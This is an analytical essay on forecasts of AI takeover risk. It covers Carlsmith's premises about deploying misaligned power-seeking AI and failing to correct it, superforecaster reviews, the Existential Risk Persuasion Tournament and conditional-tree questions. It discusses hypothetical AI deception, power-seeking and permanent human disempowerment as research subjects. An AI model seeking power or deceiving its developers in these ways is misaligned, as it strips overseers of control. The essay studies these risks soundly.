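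Thorstad, a philosopher, gave 0.5%, and the summary describes him as sceptical of permanent disempowerment. A forecaster who doubts that disempowerment would be permanent could expect terrible damage, or even a temporary loss of control, and still give a very low number. The summary lists no precedent or calculation behind the 0.5%. Thorstad also gave Alignment Difficulty a 0.1% chance, so his estimates for both steps apply to a situation he thought would almost certainly never arise.

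Tarsney accepted 50% for Disempowerment, but thought it plausible that if humans lost power to AI systems, they morally should have given those systems power in the first place. This affects how bad the outcome would be but leaves open whether people could prevent it.

Aschenbrenner's 20% is not directly comparable with Carlsmith's 40%, because Aschenbrenner mostly counted only catastrophic losses of power. He thought people would fight hard against an AI system with terrible aims but might let a slightly misaligned one take over, such as a system that raised economic output but neglected opera. Carlsmith's premise includes such a takeover if it is unintended and permanent. Aschenbrenner said that if he had counted these milder cases under Disempowerment, he would have lowered his 50% probability that disempowerment is a catastrophe. He gave no figure for Disempowerment on that wider definition.

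## The Good Judgment superforecasters who reviewed the report

Open Philanthropy had chosen the invited reviewers of Carlsmith's report for their views and backgrounds rather than for their forecasting skill. A second review used Good Judgment's superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract for them to read the report and give their own probabilities for its premises. The idea came in 2022 from the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding after FTX collapsed.

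The superforecasters gave both steps much lower probabilities than Carlsmith did. Their final median was 25% for High-Impact Failures, compared with his 65%, and 5% for Disempowerment, compared with his 40%.

### How Good Judgment ran the review

Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of whom described themselves as AI experts, first worked alone, and Good Judgment collected their answers in September 2022. It then posted the questions on a platform where the forecasters could work as a team, challenge each other and revise their forecasts. Twelve more superforecasters joined at this stage. Good Judgment reopened the questions for final changes in May 2023 and took the median of everyone's most recent forecast.

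The survey closely resembled the form that Aschenbrenner and the other invited reviewers had filled in, so it used the same loosely defined claims. It also asked about the multi-stage fallacy, which Soares had raised, by having forecasters say whether the product of their answers differed from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction.

The superforecasters read Carlsmith's estimates in the report, so anchoring was again possible, but it doesn't seem to have been strong. None of the 21 gave his estimate of 65% for High-Impact Failures, and only one gave his estimate of 40% for Disempowerment.

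### The estimates

| Premise | Median working alone, September 2022 | Final median, May 2023 | Carlsmith, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 67.5% | 80% | 65% |
| Incentives | 85% | 90% | 80% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 50% | 58% | 40% |
| High-Impact Failures (deployment) | 30% | 25% | 65% |
| Disempowerment (correction) | 13.5% | 5% | 40% |
| Catastrophe | 76.5% | 40% | 95% |
| Overall, as stated | 0.3% | 1% | 5% |

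The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises. Multiplying their final medians gives about a 42% chance that all three hold, twice his 21%. As a result, the two sides nearly agree on how likely misaligned AI is to cause trillion-dollar damage by 2070. The superforecasters' medians imply about 10%, and Carlsmith's estimates imply 13.5%. They disagree mainly about what happens after that. The superforecasters' medians imply about a 0.5% chance that humanity permanently loses power, while Carlsmith's estimates imply 5.4%.

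The individual answers behind these medians differ widely. When the 21 forecasters worked alone, their estimates for High-Impact Failures ranged from 0.001% to 100%, with the middle half between 5% and 50%. Their estimates for Disempowerment ranged from 0% to 70%, with the middle half between 1% and 29%. The table gives each person's September 2022 answers and two products calculated from them.

| Forecaster | Alignment Difficulty | High-Impact Failures | Disempowerment | Two steps multiplied | All six premises multiplied | Overall, as stated |
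|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI expert 1 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.04% | 0.00001% | 0.000009% |
| AI expert 2 | 60% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AI expert 3 | 70% | 30% | 70% | 21% | 7.8% | 7.7% |
| AI expert 4 | 70% | 7% | 5% | 0.35% | 0.007% | 5% |
| AI expert 5 | 40% | 80% | 12% | 9.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| AI expert 6 | 50% | 2% | 50% | 1% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| AI expert 7 | 80% | 20% | 33% | 6.6% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
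| AI expert 8 | 100% | 0.001% | 1% | 0.00001% | 0.000002% | 0.000002% |
| AI expert 9 | 95% | 40% | 15% | 6% | 0.4% | 15% |
| AI expert 10 | 49% | 0.054% | 29% | 0.02% | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| Non-expert 1 | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert 2 | 50% | 25% | 40% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Non-expert 3 | 5% | 60% | 1% | 0.6% | 0.01% | less than 1% |
| Non-expert 4 | 10% | 60% | 30% | 18% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
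| Non-expert 5 | 40% | 40% | 4% | 1.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Non-expert 6 | 100% | 100% | 20% | 20% | 16% | 12% |
| Non-expert 7 | 40% | 35% | 20% | 7% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Non-expert 8 | no answer | 5% | less than 0.5% | less than 0.03% | none | well below 0.5% |
| Non-expert 9 | 50% | 15% | 1% | 0.15% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Non-expert 10 | 10% | 3% | 0.5% | 0.02% | 0.0002% | 20% or around 0% |
| Non-expert 11 | 20% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

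Carlsmith made two changes when he published these answers. AI expert 10 had answered every question twice, using two definitions of strategic awareness, and Carlsmith averaged the pairs. Non-expert 8's original data had 0.01% in several places where Carlsmith thought the written review supported a different answer, so he replaced those numbers with words. The published median for Disempowerment leaves out that forecaster's "less than .5%". Counting it as a low answer would lower the median from 13.5% to 12%.

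The highest joint probability that any of the 21 superforecasters gave the two steps was 21%, below Carlsmith's 26%, and the median was 1.6%. Two thought High-Impact Failures more likely than he did, at 80% and 100%, but gave only 12% and 20% for Disempowerment. Two others exceeded his 40% for Disempowerment but gave 30% and 2% for High-Impact Failures.

### Whether discussion lowered the numbers

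Between September 2022 and May 2023, the median forecast for Disempowerment fell from 13.5% to 5%. Twelve of the forecasters behind the second median had not contributed to the first, so the fall may not have come from sceptics persuading the others in the team discussion.

The newcomers could have produced the whole fall in the medians even if the discussion changed nobody's mind. If none of the original 21 changed their answers, and eight of the twelve newcomers gave less than 5% for Disempowerment while the other four gave more, the median of all 33 would be exactly 5%. Similarly, if seven newcomers gave less than 25% for High-Impact Failures and five gave more, that median would fall from 30% to 25%.

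The two rounds were also eight months apart, and in that time OpenAI released ChatGPT (November 2022) and GPT-4 (March 2023), which may help explain why the median for Timelines rose. Such news is less likely to explain the largest change, the drop in Catastrophe from 76.5% to 40%. Whether a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe is largely an ethical question, and improvements in chatbots provide little evidence about it.

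The stated total rose from 0.3% to 1%, although the product of the six medians fell from about 0.9% to 0.2%. So the group became more doubtful about the later premises but somewhat more worried overall.

### AI experts and the others

On High-Impact Failures, the median was 13.5% among the ten AI experts and 40% among the other eleven. Five of the experts and two of the others gave less than 10%. The groups are small, and if expertise made no difference, the chance of a gap this large would be a little under 10%, based on a standard test that compares the ranking of the answers. On Disempowerment, the medians were close, at 13.5% for the experts and 10% for the others.

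The experts were more pessimistic than the non-experts about alignment but less pessimistic about the damage that would follow. Their median for the Alignment Difficulty premise was 65%, compared with 40% for the non-experts. Multiplying each person's answers to the two premises gives similar medians, about 9% for the experts and 11% for the non-experts.

Because Alignment Difficulty already covers part of the deployment question, forecasters can divide the same doubt differently between that premise and High-Impact Failures. Someone who counts many mildly flawed systems as misaligned will give a high probability to Alignment Difficulty and a low one to High-Impact Failures, because most of those systems would never cause $1 trillion of damage. Someone who counts only severely flawed systems will do the reverse. This may explain most of the difference between experts and non-experts on deployment,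 and part of the difference between the superforecasters and Carlsmith. The second difference shrinks from a factor of 2.6 on High-Impact Failures alone to 1.8 when the two premises are combined.

### Possible reasons for the low numbers

Good Judgment published the reviews by 17 of the 21 forecasters, along with summaries of the comments on each question. The other four, all AI experts, declined to make their reviews public. They include the forecasters who gave the lowest estimate for High-Impact Failures (0.001%) and the highest for Disempowerment (70%), so readers cannot check the reasoning behind either estimate.

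The 0.001% chance of trillion-dollar damage is particularly hard to interpret because the same forecaster, AI expert 8, gave 100% to Alignment Difficulty. This forecaster might have been almost sure that nobody would deploy misaligned systems, or that the systems would do little harm.

AI expert 6 gave 2% for High-Impact Failures and 50% for Disempowerment, the same pattern as Anonymous 1 among the invited reviewers, and seems to expect failures to be prevented. Non-expert 3 gave 60% and 1%, the same pattern as Anonymous 2, and seems to expect failures to be corrected after they happen. Their joint probabilities are still close, at 1% and 0.6%.

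Five of the 21 superforecasters gave each of the two steps a probability below 10%. They may have been confident that people heed warnings, or they may have doubted that AI systems will be powerful enough to do great harm.

The 2070 deadline may also have lowered the estimates, because every premise has to come true by then. In separate questions, the group's final median probabilities for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do) were 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. A forecaster who expects the most capable systems to arrive in the 2060s leaves only a few years for deployment, damage and a permanent loss of power, so a low estimate from that forecaster reflects doubt about the timing as well as trust in human caution.

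### Answers that conflict with each other

Thirteen of the 21 superforecasters gave overall probabilities that closely match the product of their six answers, allowing for rounding. They probably multiplied their answers to get these totals, so the totals are not an independent check on the individual steps. Three answered in words rather than numbers. The other five gave totals that differ from the product, two of them by a lot.

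AI expert 4's answers multiply to about 0.007%, but this forecaster stated a total of 5%, roughly 700 times as much. The forecaster's answers up to and including High-Impact Failures imply only a 2.4% chance of trillion-dollar damage, so the chance of a catastrophe that requires such damage cannot be 5%. AI expert 9's answers multiply to about 0.4%, but this forecaster stated a total of 15%.

Both people stated a total equal to their own answer for Disempowerment. This could be a coincidence, or they could have judged the overall risk directly because they distrusted the multiplication. They might also have answered the Disempowerment question without assuming that the earlier premises are true. That would matter a lot for AI expert 9, whose earlier answers imply about a 27% chance of trillion-dollar damage. If the 15% was meant as the overall probability of disempowerment, then the probability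 of disempowerment after such damage is 15% divided by 27%, or about 55%. This would make the forecaster more pessimistic than Carlsmith about correction, rather than much more optimistic.

Non-expert 10 gave the total as "20% or around 0%". They also gave 20% for Catastrophe, and their six answers multiply to 0.0002%, so the two totals may correspond to two readings of the question, one that assumes the earlier premises and one that doesn't. AI expert 10 stated a total of 0.1%, about 20 times the product of their answers, although Carlsmith's averaging makes that comparison unreliable. The other two differences are small, with non-expert 1 stating 5% against a product of 2.8% and non-expert 6 stating 12% against 16%.

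The same suspicion applies to some answers on Catastrophe, which four AI experts put at 10% or less, one of them at 0.1%. Read literally, they thought that if nearly all of humanity permanently lost power to misaligned AI, this would very probably not be an existential catastrophe. A person can hold that view on ethical grounds, as Tarsney's comments suggested. But some of the four may have forgotten to assume the earlier premises, and if they made the same mistake on the previous question, Disempowerment, their answers to it are too low.

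### One per cent and six per cent

The group's final medians for the premises multiply to about 0.2%, but the median of the stated totals was 1%. This mismatch can arise even if each person's answers are consistent. Suppose three people judge two steps. One gives 90% and 10%, another gives 10% and 90%, and the third gives 10% to both. The median for each step is 10%, so the medians multiply to 1%, but the three personal totals are 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%. The mismatch is therefore weak evidence that splitting the argument into premises led the superforecasters to underestimate the risk, although Soares would have predicted it.

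Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters to assume that AGI exists by 2070 and to estimate the probability that, by 2200, humanity will go extinct or have its future potential drastically curtailed because it loses control of AGI. Their final median estimate was 6%.

Much of the gap between 1% and 6% comes from differences between the questions. The 6% assumes that AGI arrives by 2070, which the group gave only a 40% chance. Multiplying the two gives about a 2.4% chance that AGI arrives by then and causes a catastrophe by 2200. This is compatible with the 1%, because it allows 130 more years for a catastrophe to happen. The 6% question also doesn't require strong incentives, trillion-dollar damage or any other particular route to catastrophe.

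The superforecasters put the chance of a disastrous loss of control at about one in seventeen once AGI exists. Someone who looked only at their medians for High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment, which give a joint probability of 1.25%, might think they were almost certain that people would prevent or correct a loss of control. Carlsmith also found it odd that the group gave 80% to APS systems being feasible by 2070 but only 40% to AGI existing by then. He accepted that the definitions differ enough to make the two figures compatible, but he wasn't sure that the differences justified so large a gap.

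### Carlsmith's response

Carlsmith gave several reasons for lowering his own estimate only a little. He had considered the written arguments in the reviews, and they had not changed his view much. He was also unsure how much weight to give the forecasts where he found no persuasive argument behind them, especially on long-term questions, where superforecasters have less of a proven record. And he already knew that many thoughtful people put the risk lower than he did, so he had allowed for some disagreement of this kind.

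He was least inclined to defer on Catastrophe, which he considered largely a question of philosophy and ethics. That reason doesn't apply to the two steps, because whether people deploy dangerous systems and whether they can stop them are factual questions, even if nobody can settle them yet.

Carlsmith also saw a weakness in judging the superforecasters by their arguments. Forecasters often know the same considerations but weigh them differently. Successful forecasters may be best at this weighing, which is hard to put into writing, so a superforecaster could make a well-judged forecast and still write an unconvincing review. Carlsmith left open how much of a superforecaster's insight readers should expect to find in the text.

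Carlsmith did think consistency required him to change his estimate somewhat. Higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, so lower numbers had to make him less worried. The size of the change depends on how surprising the result was. Suppose, for illustration, that he put the risk at 10%, thought it 80% likely that the superforecasters would give lower numbers than his, and would have gone up to 14% if they had not. Lower numbers would then have to bring his estimate down to 9%, because 80% of 9% plus 20% of 14% makes 10%. He had not written down a prediction of their numbers beforehand, but he believed he would have expected them to be lower than his.

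He treated the result as one piece of outside evidence among several. Academic economists and investors in financial markets did not seem to expect AI to cause explosive economic growth soon, which also made him somewhat more sceptical of his own reasoning. He also cited a larger Forecasting Research Institute project in which superforecasters again gave lower estimates than his.

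## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The larger project Carlsmith cited was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 forecasters estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other sources. The organisers never asked them how likely people are to deploy a dangerous AI system or to fail to stop one, so the tournament produced no estimate of either step. The forecasters' written arguments are more relevant, because several teams disagreed about whether humans would give AI systems power and could take it back.

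### What the totals include

The main AI question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or reduce the world's population below 5,000, by 2100. The median answers were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts, as Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024).

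These totals cover both steps and other conditions, including whether advanced AI arrives in time and whether it is misaligned. They also concern a different outcome from Carlsmith's Disempowerment, since billions of people could survive a permanent loss of power. Some teams counted cases without misaligned power-seeking, such as a nuclear war that starts because a military relied too heavily on AI in its planning.

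The organisers also asked about an AI catastrophe, meaning the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. The median forecast by 2100 was 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among AI experts. Dividing the median extinction forecasts by these figures gives roughly an 18% chance that a catastrophe ends in extinction for the superforecasters, and 25% for the experts. The groups therefore differ more on the chance of a catastrophe, where the experts' figure is almost six times the superforecasters', than on the chance that one ends in extinction, where it is 1.4 times. The two questions do not separate deployment from the failure to correct it, because 10% of today's population is about 800 million people, which is far beyond Carlsmith's $1 trillion of damage. A forecaster who expects people to correct failures early would already have given the catastrophe a low probability.

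### Assuming that AGI arrives by 2070

In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI had arisen by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world to a similar degree. Not all participants answered the survey, so the first row of the table gives the tournament forecasts of only those who did.

| Median probability of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
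|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

The assumption removes doubt about whether AGI will exist in time, yet the experts' median is still six times the superforecasters'. Different timelines therefore explain only a small part of the ratio between the two medians. The gap between them grows under the assumption, from less than 2 percentage points to 5.

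Moving the deadline to 2200 shrinks the ratio much more, because the superforecasters' median triples while the experts' barely changes. Some superforecasters may think that AGI would take generations to become deadly, which is different from thinking that people would keep it under control.

A single number still covers everything that happens after AGI arrives. A superforecaster who answered 1% might expect companies to hold back dangerous systems, armies to destroy them, or people on remote islands to survive, or might doubt that AGI would be very powerful. The two groups did disagree about AGI's effects. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2–3%.

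The wording of the survey question also makes the rise from 0.225% to 1% weaker evidence than it first appears. The institute labelled the answers as extinction risk from AI, but the question it published asks for the probability of human extinction without naming a cause. Respondents may well have understood that it was about AI. If they took it literally, however, assuming AGI may hardly have raised their estimates, because the tournament's medians for extinction from any cause by 2100 were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts, the same as the answers that assume AGI.

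### Whether people would give AI control

Each team wrote a rationale summarizing its members' arguments, and the institute's staff then grouped these arguments by topic. Much of the discussion of AI was about how fast it would progress, whether it would be aligned and whether people would use risky advanced systems. Karger cautioned Rodriguez and Harris that the summaries reflect the researchers' reading of a very large body of text. The teams also did not assign probabilities to individual arguments, so nobody can tell how much each one affected a forecast.

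Forecasters with low estimates expected people to recognise the danger and keep control. One team wrote that a human would always be "kept in the loop", meaning that a person would have to approve important decisions. Another expected that nobody would let AI decide alone whether to use nuclear weapons. One forecaster argued that faster decisions would bring no benefit because nuclear warfare involves unavoidable delays, while a system that misread its sensors could start a war. This is a reasonable argument about what militaries stand to gain, but it covers only one use of AI. The systems in Carlsmith's argument could gain power by hacking, earning money or persuading people, even if they had no control over nuclear weapons.

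Optimists on one team also thought that rules and controls would develop if AI became dangerous. An optimist on another team suggested that the countries where most AGI researchers want to live could pass laws steering research in safer directions, and hoped to see such a law. None of the passages the institute quoted on this point includes an example of a technology that governments restrained in time, whereas Carlsmith and Aschenbrenner had offered nuclear power and vaccines.

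Some forecasters also explained how people might stop a system after it had begun to seek power. One pointed to the armed forces of the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan, and thought that any of them might attack a hostile AI while it was still trying to control mines, chip supplies and robot factories. These forces exist, but the argument also depends on governments recognising the threat and acting before the system has spread, and the forecaster cited no evidence that they would. Members of another team expected built-in fail-safes, or AI systems that keep each other in check.

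Forecasters with high estimates thought people would hand over control because AI would be efficient and convenient. They expected companies to put profit first and militaries to adopt systems they did not understand. One team argued that militaries want to respond faster to a suspected nuclear attack, so they would give AI a larger part in the decision, wrongly believing it less likely than a person to launch by mistake. This contradicts the claim that speed has no value in nuclear war. Military doctrine and purchasing plans could settle part of the dispute, but neither team cites any in its quoted passage.

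Another team imagined a successor to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment. A careless military programme builds the new worm and trains it to launch nuclear attacks, and it carries one out on 1 May to prove itself in a real situation. Stuxnet shows that states build cyberweapons, but the rest of the scenario is invented. A different team used the supply problems of the Covid-19 pandemic to argue that an AI system could do great harm by controlling logistics. The pandemic is evidence of how much damage disruption can do, but it doesn't help predict whether anyone would give an AI system that control.

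The worried forecasters also feared that a fast take-off would leave no time to respond. One supposed that developers might unexpectedly reach AGI by making a model four times larger, before companies or society had prepared. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, partly supported this fear because it could do simple arithmetic although nobody had programmed it to. That is evidence that abilities can appear without warning, but not that they would appear faster than people could react.

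One team cited a forecasting contest run by the company Hypermind, in which forecasters had underestimated AI progress in 2022 on most benchmarks (standard tests of ability) but overestimated it on the only benchmark related to safety. The team called this an isolated data point. It suggests that alignment may lag behind capability, which bears more on Carlsmith's third premise than on the two steps.

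In their rationales, sceptical teams doubted that AI could find and kill nearly everyone, noting that about two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand belong to tribes without outside contact. A forecaster who shared this doubt could expect people to deploy misaligned AI recklessly and fail to correct it, yet still give extinction a tiny probability. The superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction therefore does not show how likely they thought reckless deployment or failed correction was.

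### Four stages and little convergence

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 32 of whom specialised in AI. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Concern about AI is common in that movement, so the gap between the groups' forecasts may reflect their social circles as well as their knowledge.

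Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up of either superforecasters or experts and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged these into mixed teams. Finally, each team read other teams' forecasts and arguments and could revise again. Participants voted on which teammates had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the organisers paid the winners cash prizes.

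*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reported large disagreements and minimal convergence, although the organisers had hoped that participants would persuade each other. The experts' median forecast for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%. The superforecasters' median fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, further from the experts' view. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that either persuasion or news about AI safety at the time might explain the experts' move.

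### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check

Organisers normally reward forecasters according to how well their answers match what happened. They could do this for questions about events up to 2030, but not for extinction by 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had argued that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback is slow and forecasters lack good short-term indicators.

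For the later dates, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other people's forecasts. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed dividing skilled forecasters into two separate groups and asking each person to predict the other group's median. The prize is inversely proportional to the square of the error. If the other group's median is 2%, someone who answers 4% receives a quarter as much as someone who answers 3%, because their error is twice as large.

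The hope is that forecasters can best predict careful people's answers by working out the answer carefully themselves. Karger and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with three forecasters estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win money only if their answers match. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing their answer alone, so the prize alone gives them no more reason to choose the careful answer than the others.

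The problem in the example disappears under two assumptions: everyone knows that at least one forecaster always works hard, and everyone expects hard work to lead to the same answer. Lazy answers then cannot match the hard-working forecaster's, so only a careful answer can win. The second assumption is doubtful for AI risk, where people have studied the same arguments at length and still reached different answers.

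Private knowledge causes another difficulty, because a forecaster gains nothing from using a fact that the other group doesn't know. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5% (0.9^50). Large teams help with facts people can look up, but less with judgements that are hard to explain, such as a sense of how a particular company would behave under pressure.

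Some experimental evidence supports the method. Karger and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to different incentives and found that reciprocal scoring produced forecasts as accurate as ordinary scoring did. Both groups forecast more accurately than a control group with neither incentive. The experiment had to use questions with known outcomes, so it could not test forecasts about the end of the century.

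In the tournament, people with higher reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted other participants' forecasts, tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. Superforecasters scored better than experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; both groups predicted the experts equally well. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts, so their advantage may come from knowing each other's opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that the two groups have been about equally accurate on questions that have since resolved.

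Participants understood the scoring rule differently. The institute says it asked for each person's own forecast and, separately, for predictions of what others would say, so people could predict the consensus and still disagree with it. Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, wrote in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2023) that the score depended on how well a person's forecast matched the median. He worried that this encouraged groupthink, though he thought the incentive was weak. Anyone who understood the score as he did had a reason to move towards the common view, including on whether regulators would act.

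### What participants said about the debate

McCluskey thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. They asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions each and encouraged them to look at more. He would have preferred to argue about when AGI becomes dangerous and how suddenly it might pass human ability, since both affect whether people would have time to correct a system. The persuasion stages lasted nearly three months, but he thought most of the benefit came in the first couple of weeks.

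McCluskey also found it hard to learn the reasons behind people's doubts. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype, as in earlier periods when AI had disappointed. One didn't see how AI could understand causes, and McCluskey made headway by pointing to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on the subject. He guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact this century came from different beliefs about how powerful it would become. If he is right, much of the gap has little to do with how much people trust companies or governments.

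Other participants described worse problems. One said that only about a third of their group joined the discussion, and that a teammate thought extinction was impossible unless God decided to end the world. Another saw forecasters give an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, even though anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. A sceptic complained that the people worried about AI had only a superficial understanding of machine learning, and McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in it. But one participant thought the best discussions came in the later stages, and an expert recalled persuading several people to raise their estimates.

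These are individual recollections, and each person saw only part of the tournament. They fit the dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. Karger acknowledged to Rodriguez and Harris that the organisers had not required calls or guided people towards the source of a disagreement.

### The forecasts that participants saw

The organisers gave participants a list of seven earlier estimates of AI risk. Four were 5%, and the others were 10%, 0.05% and a range from 0 to 10%. The experts' median started at 6% and ended at 3%, so critics suspected that the list had anchored them. But the superforecasters were given the same list and ended at less than a tenth of its most common figure. The experts may also have held views similar to the listed estimates before they saw them.

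Anchoring could also have kept high estimates down. One participant, who put the chance of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that others saw Carlsmith's figure and the philosopher Toby Ord's 10% as the most pessimistic respectable views and did not want to exceed them. Karger saw experts base forecasts on Ord's book *The Precipice*, and superforecasters reply that it was one philosopher's opinion. Another participant recalled that about an eighth of their group had followed Carlsmith's calculation with their own numbers. Those people must have thought about the separate steps, but the organisers asked only for totals, and the totals they gave depended partly on how Carlsmith had divided the problem.

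### Percentages and odds

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. Their median probability of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, was 5%, according to Karger's tournament report. A follow-up survey of people from the same sample used a different format, in which respondents saw ten examples of probabilities and then filled in X in "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

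This time, respondents gave odds instead of percentages and also saw examples, including a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. The median for extinction is close to the 1-in-10-million example, so the examples may have mattered more than the odds format. To separate the effects, researchers could show one group the same examples as percentages and give another group odds with examples of more common events.

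An institute employee expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, because most experts already held considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but nobody tested it in the tournament. Even an effect a thousand times weaker would change an estimate by a factor of 750.

The result casts more doubt on tiny probabilities than on numbers like Carlsmith's 65% and 40%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that most research on how to elicit forecasts uses questions with true probabilities between 20% and 80%. Many estimates for the two steps fall in that range, but some of the most optimistic fall below it. Thorstad's 0.5% for Disempowerment and AI expert 8's 0.001% for High-Impact Failures are so low that both forecasters might have given very different numbers, with the same beliefs, if the questions had been in a different format.

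## Forecasts of warnings, shutdowns and failed responses

A forecast of extinction combines two judgements, one about what AI systems will do and one about how people will respond. Forecasters can separate the two only if the questions mention a warning or a response. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) wrote several such questions for the Forecasting Research Institute and, in *Conditional Trees*, reported the answers of eight superforecasters who doubted that AI would cause extinction and eleven experts who worried that it might. Compared with the experts, the superforecasters on average thought it more likely that politicians would pay little attention to a serious alignment problem, but much less dangerous if they did.

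### How the researchers wrote the questions

The researchers first interviewed 24 people, 21 of them specialists in AI or existential risk. They asked each person for the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and then for events that would substantially change that probability. The answers produce a "conditional tree", a diagram in which each event splits the future into branches with different levels of risk.

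In at least eight of the events that interviewees described, the response fails or never comes. One person imagined AI systems whose deception leads to deaths or financial losses, while nobody has good ideas for stopping them and politicians take little interest. Another imagined companies that rely on AI for major decisions, do as much damage as a large oil spill, and carry on doing it.

The institute's staff turned these ideas into 75 questions that they tried to make strict enough for someone to settle later, and some of the detail was lost. The idea about deception and uninterested politicians became a question about two accidents at least two years apart, each killing at least 200 people or costing at least $2 billion. But a second accident can happen despite a serious response to the first, and luck might prevent one even if people are careless.

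A more hopeful idea changed in a similar way. Originally, a disaster would lead the United States, China and other countries to cooperate closely on alignment. The final question was whether an international body on AI standards will exist by 2050, with the United States and China as members, a budget of at least $20 million and leaders who understand the risks, whether or not a disaster comes first. These changes made the questions easier to settle but removed the link between the warning and the response.

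For most of the 75 questions, the researchers collected only quick judgements, which took about a minute each. They chose a few questions for a longer survey, in which the superforecasters spent around 20 minutes on each. The experts had less time, so each answered a random selection of three or six. Each of these questions therefore has at most six answers from experts, compared with seven or eight from superforecasters.

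The superforecasters' initial estimates of extinction averaged 0.25%, and the experts' averaged 16.8%. The researchers chose participants from two opposing camps, so this gap does not measure disagreement among forecasters in general. The superforecasters had already debated AI risk at length with concerned experts in an earlier project at the institute.

### Relative risk

McCaslin and colleagues measured how much an event would worry someone by calculating its relative risk, which is the person's estimate of extinction risk if the event happens divided by their current estimate. For example, if someone gives extinction a 2% chance and would raise that to 5% after a particular AI accident, the relative risk is 5 ÷ 2, or 2.5. A relative risk of 1 means that the event would not change the person's estimate, and a value below 1 means that it would lower the estimate.

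Relative risk also cannot exceed 1 divided by the probability the person gives the event. If the person in the example gives the accident a 20% chance, futures with an accident contribute 20% × 5%, or 1 percentage point, of their 2%, and futures without one contribute the other point. If they give the accident a 40% chance, futures with an accident account for the whole 2%, so a relative risk above 2.5 would contradict their own estimate. Someone who thinks an event is 66% likely can report a relative risk of at most about 1.5, however alarming they would find the event.

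A high relative risk doesn't mean that the event would cause extinction, because the researchers also allowed events that are only signs of danger.

The table shows each group's averages for five events.

| Event | Probability, superforecasters | Probability, experts | Relative risk, superforecasters | Relative risk, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response barely reduces the risk (by 2050) | 6% | no data | 23 | no data |
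| Developers try to disable a costly AI system that has sought power (by 2050) | 38% | 54% | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| A leading company's AI system behaves deceptively (by 2030) | 32% | 66% | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| High spending on AI, difficult alignment and limited attention in the US Congress (by 2070) | 38% | 19% | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| AI systems stop many people from voting, travelling or using their money, among other things (by 2030) | 16% | 37% | 13 | 1.9 |

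### A million deaths and a failed response

The question about a million deaths comes closest to the correction step, because it covers the response as well as the damage. It has three conditions. By 2050, AI systems must kill more than a million people in one incident, or in related incidents within a year. A panel of experts must judge that the people nominally in control did not intend those deaths. Within the next two years, a panel must also judge that the worldwide response has reduced the chance of a similar incident in the following three years by less than 10%.

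The last condition describes an almost complete failure. Suppose the chance of another such disaster was 20% and the response cut it to 17%. If the 10% refers to a proportional cut, the answer would be "no", although few people would call that response adequate. However, a strong law that took three years to pass would come too late to count.

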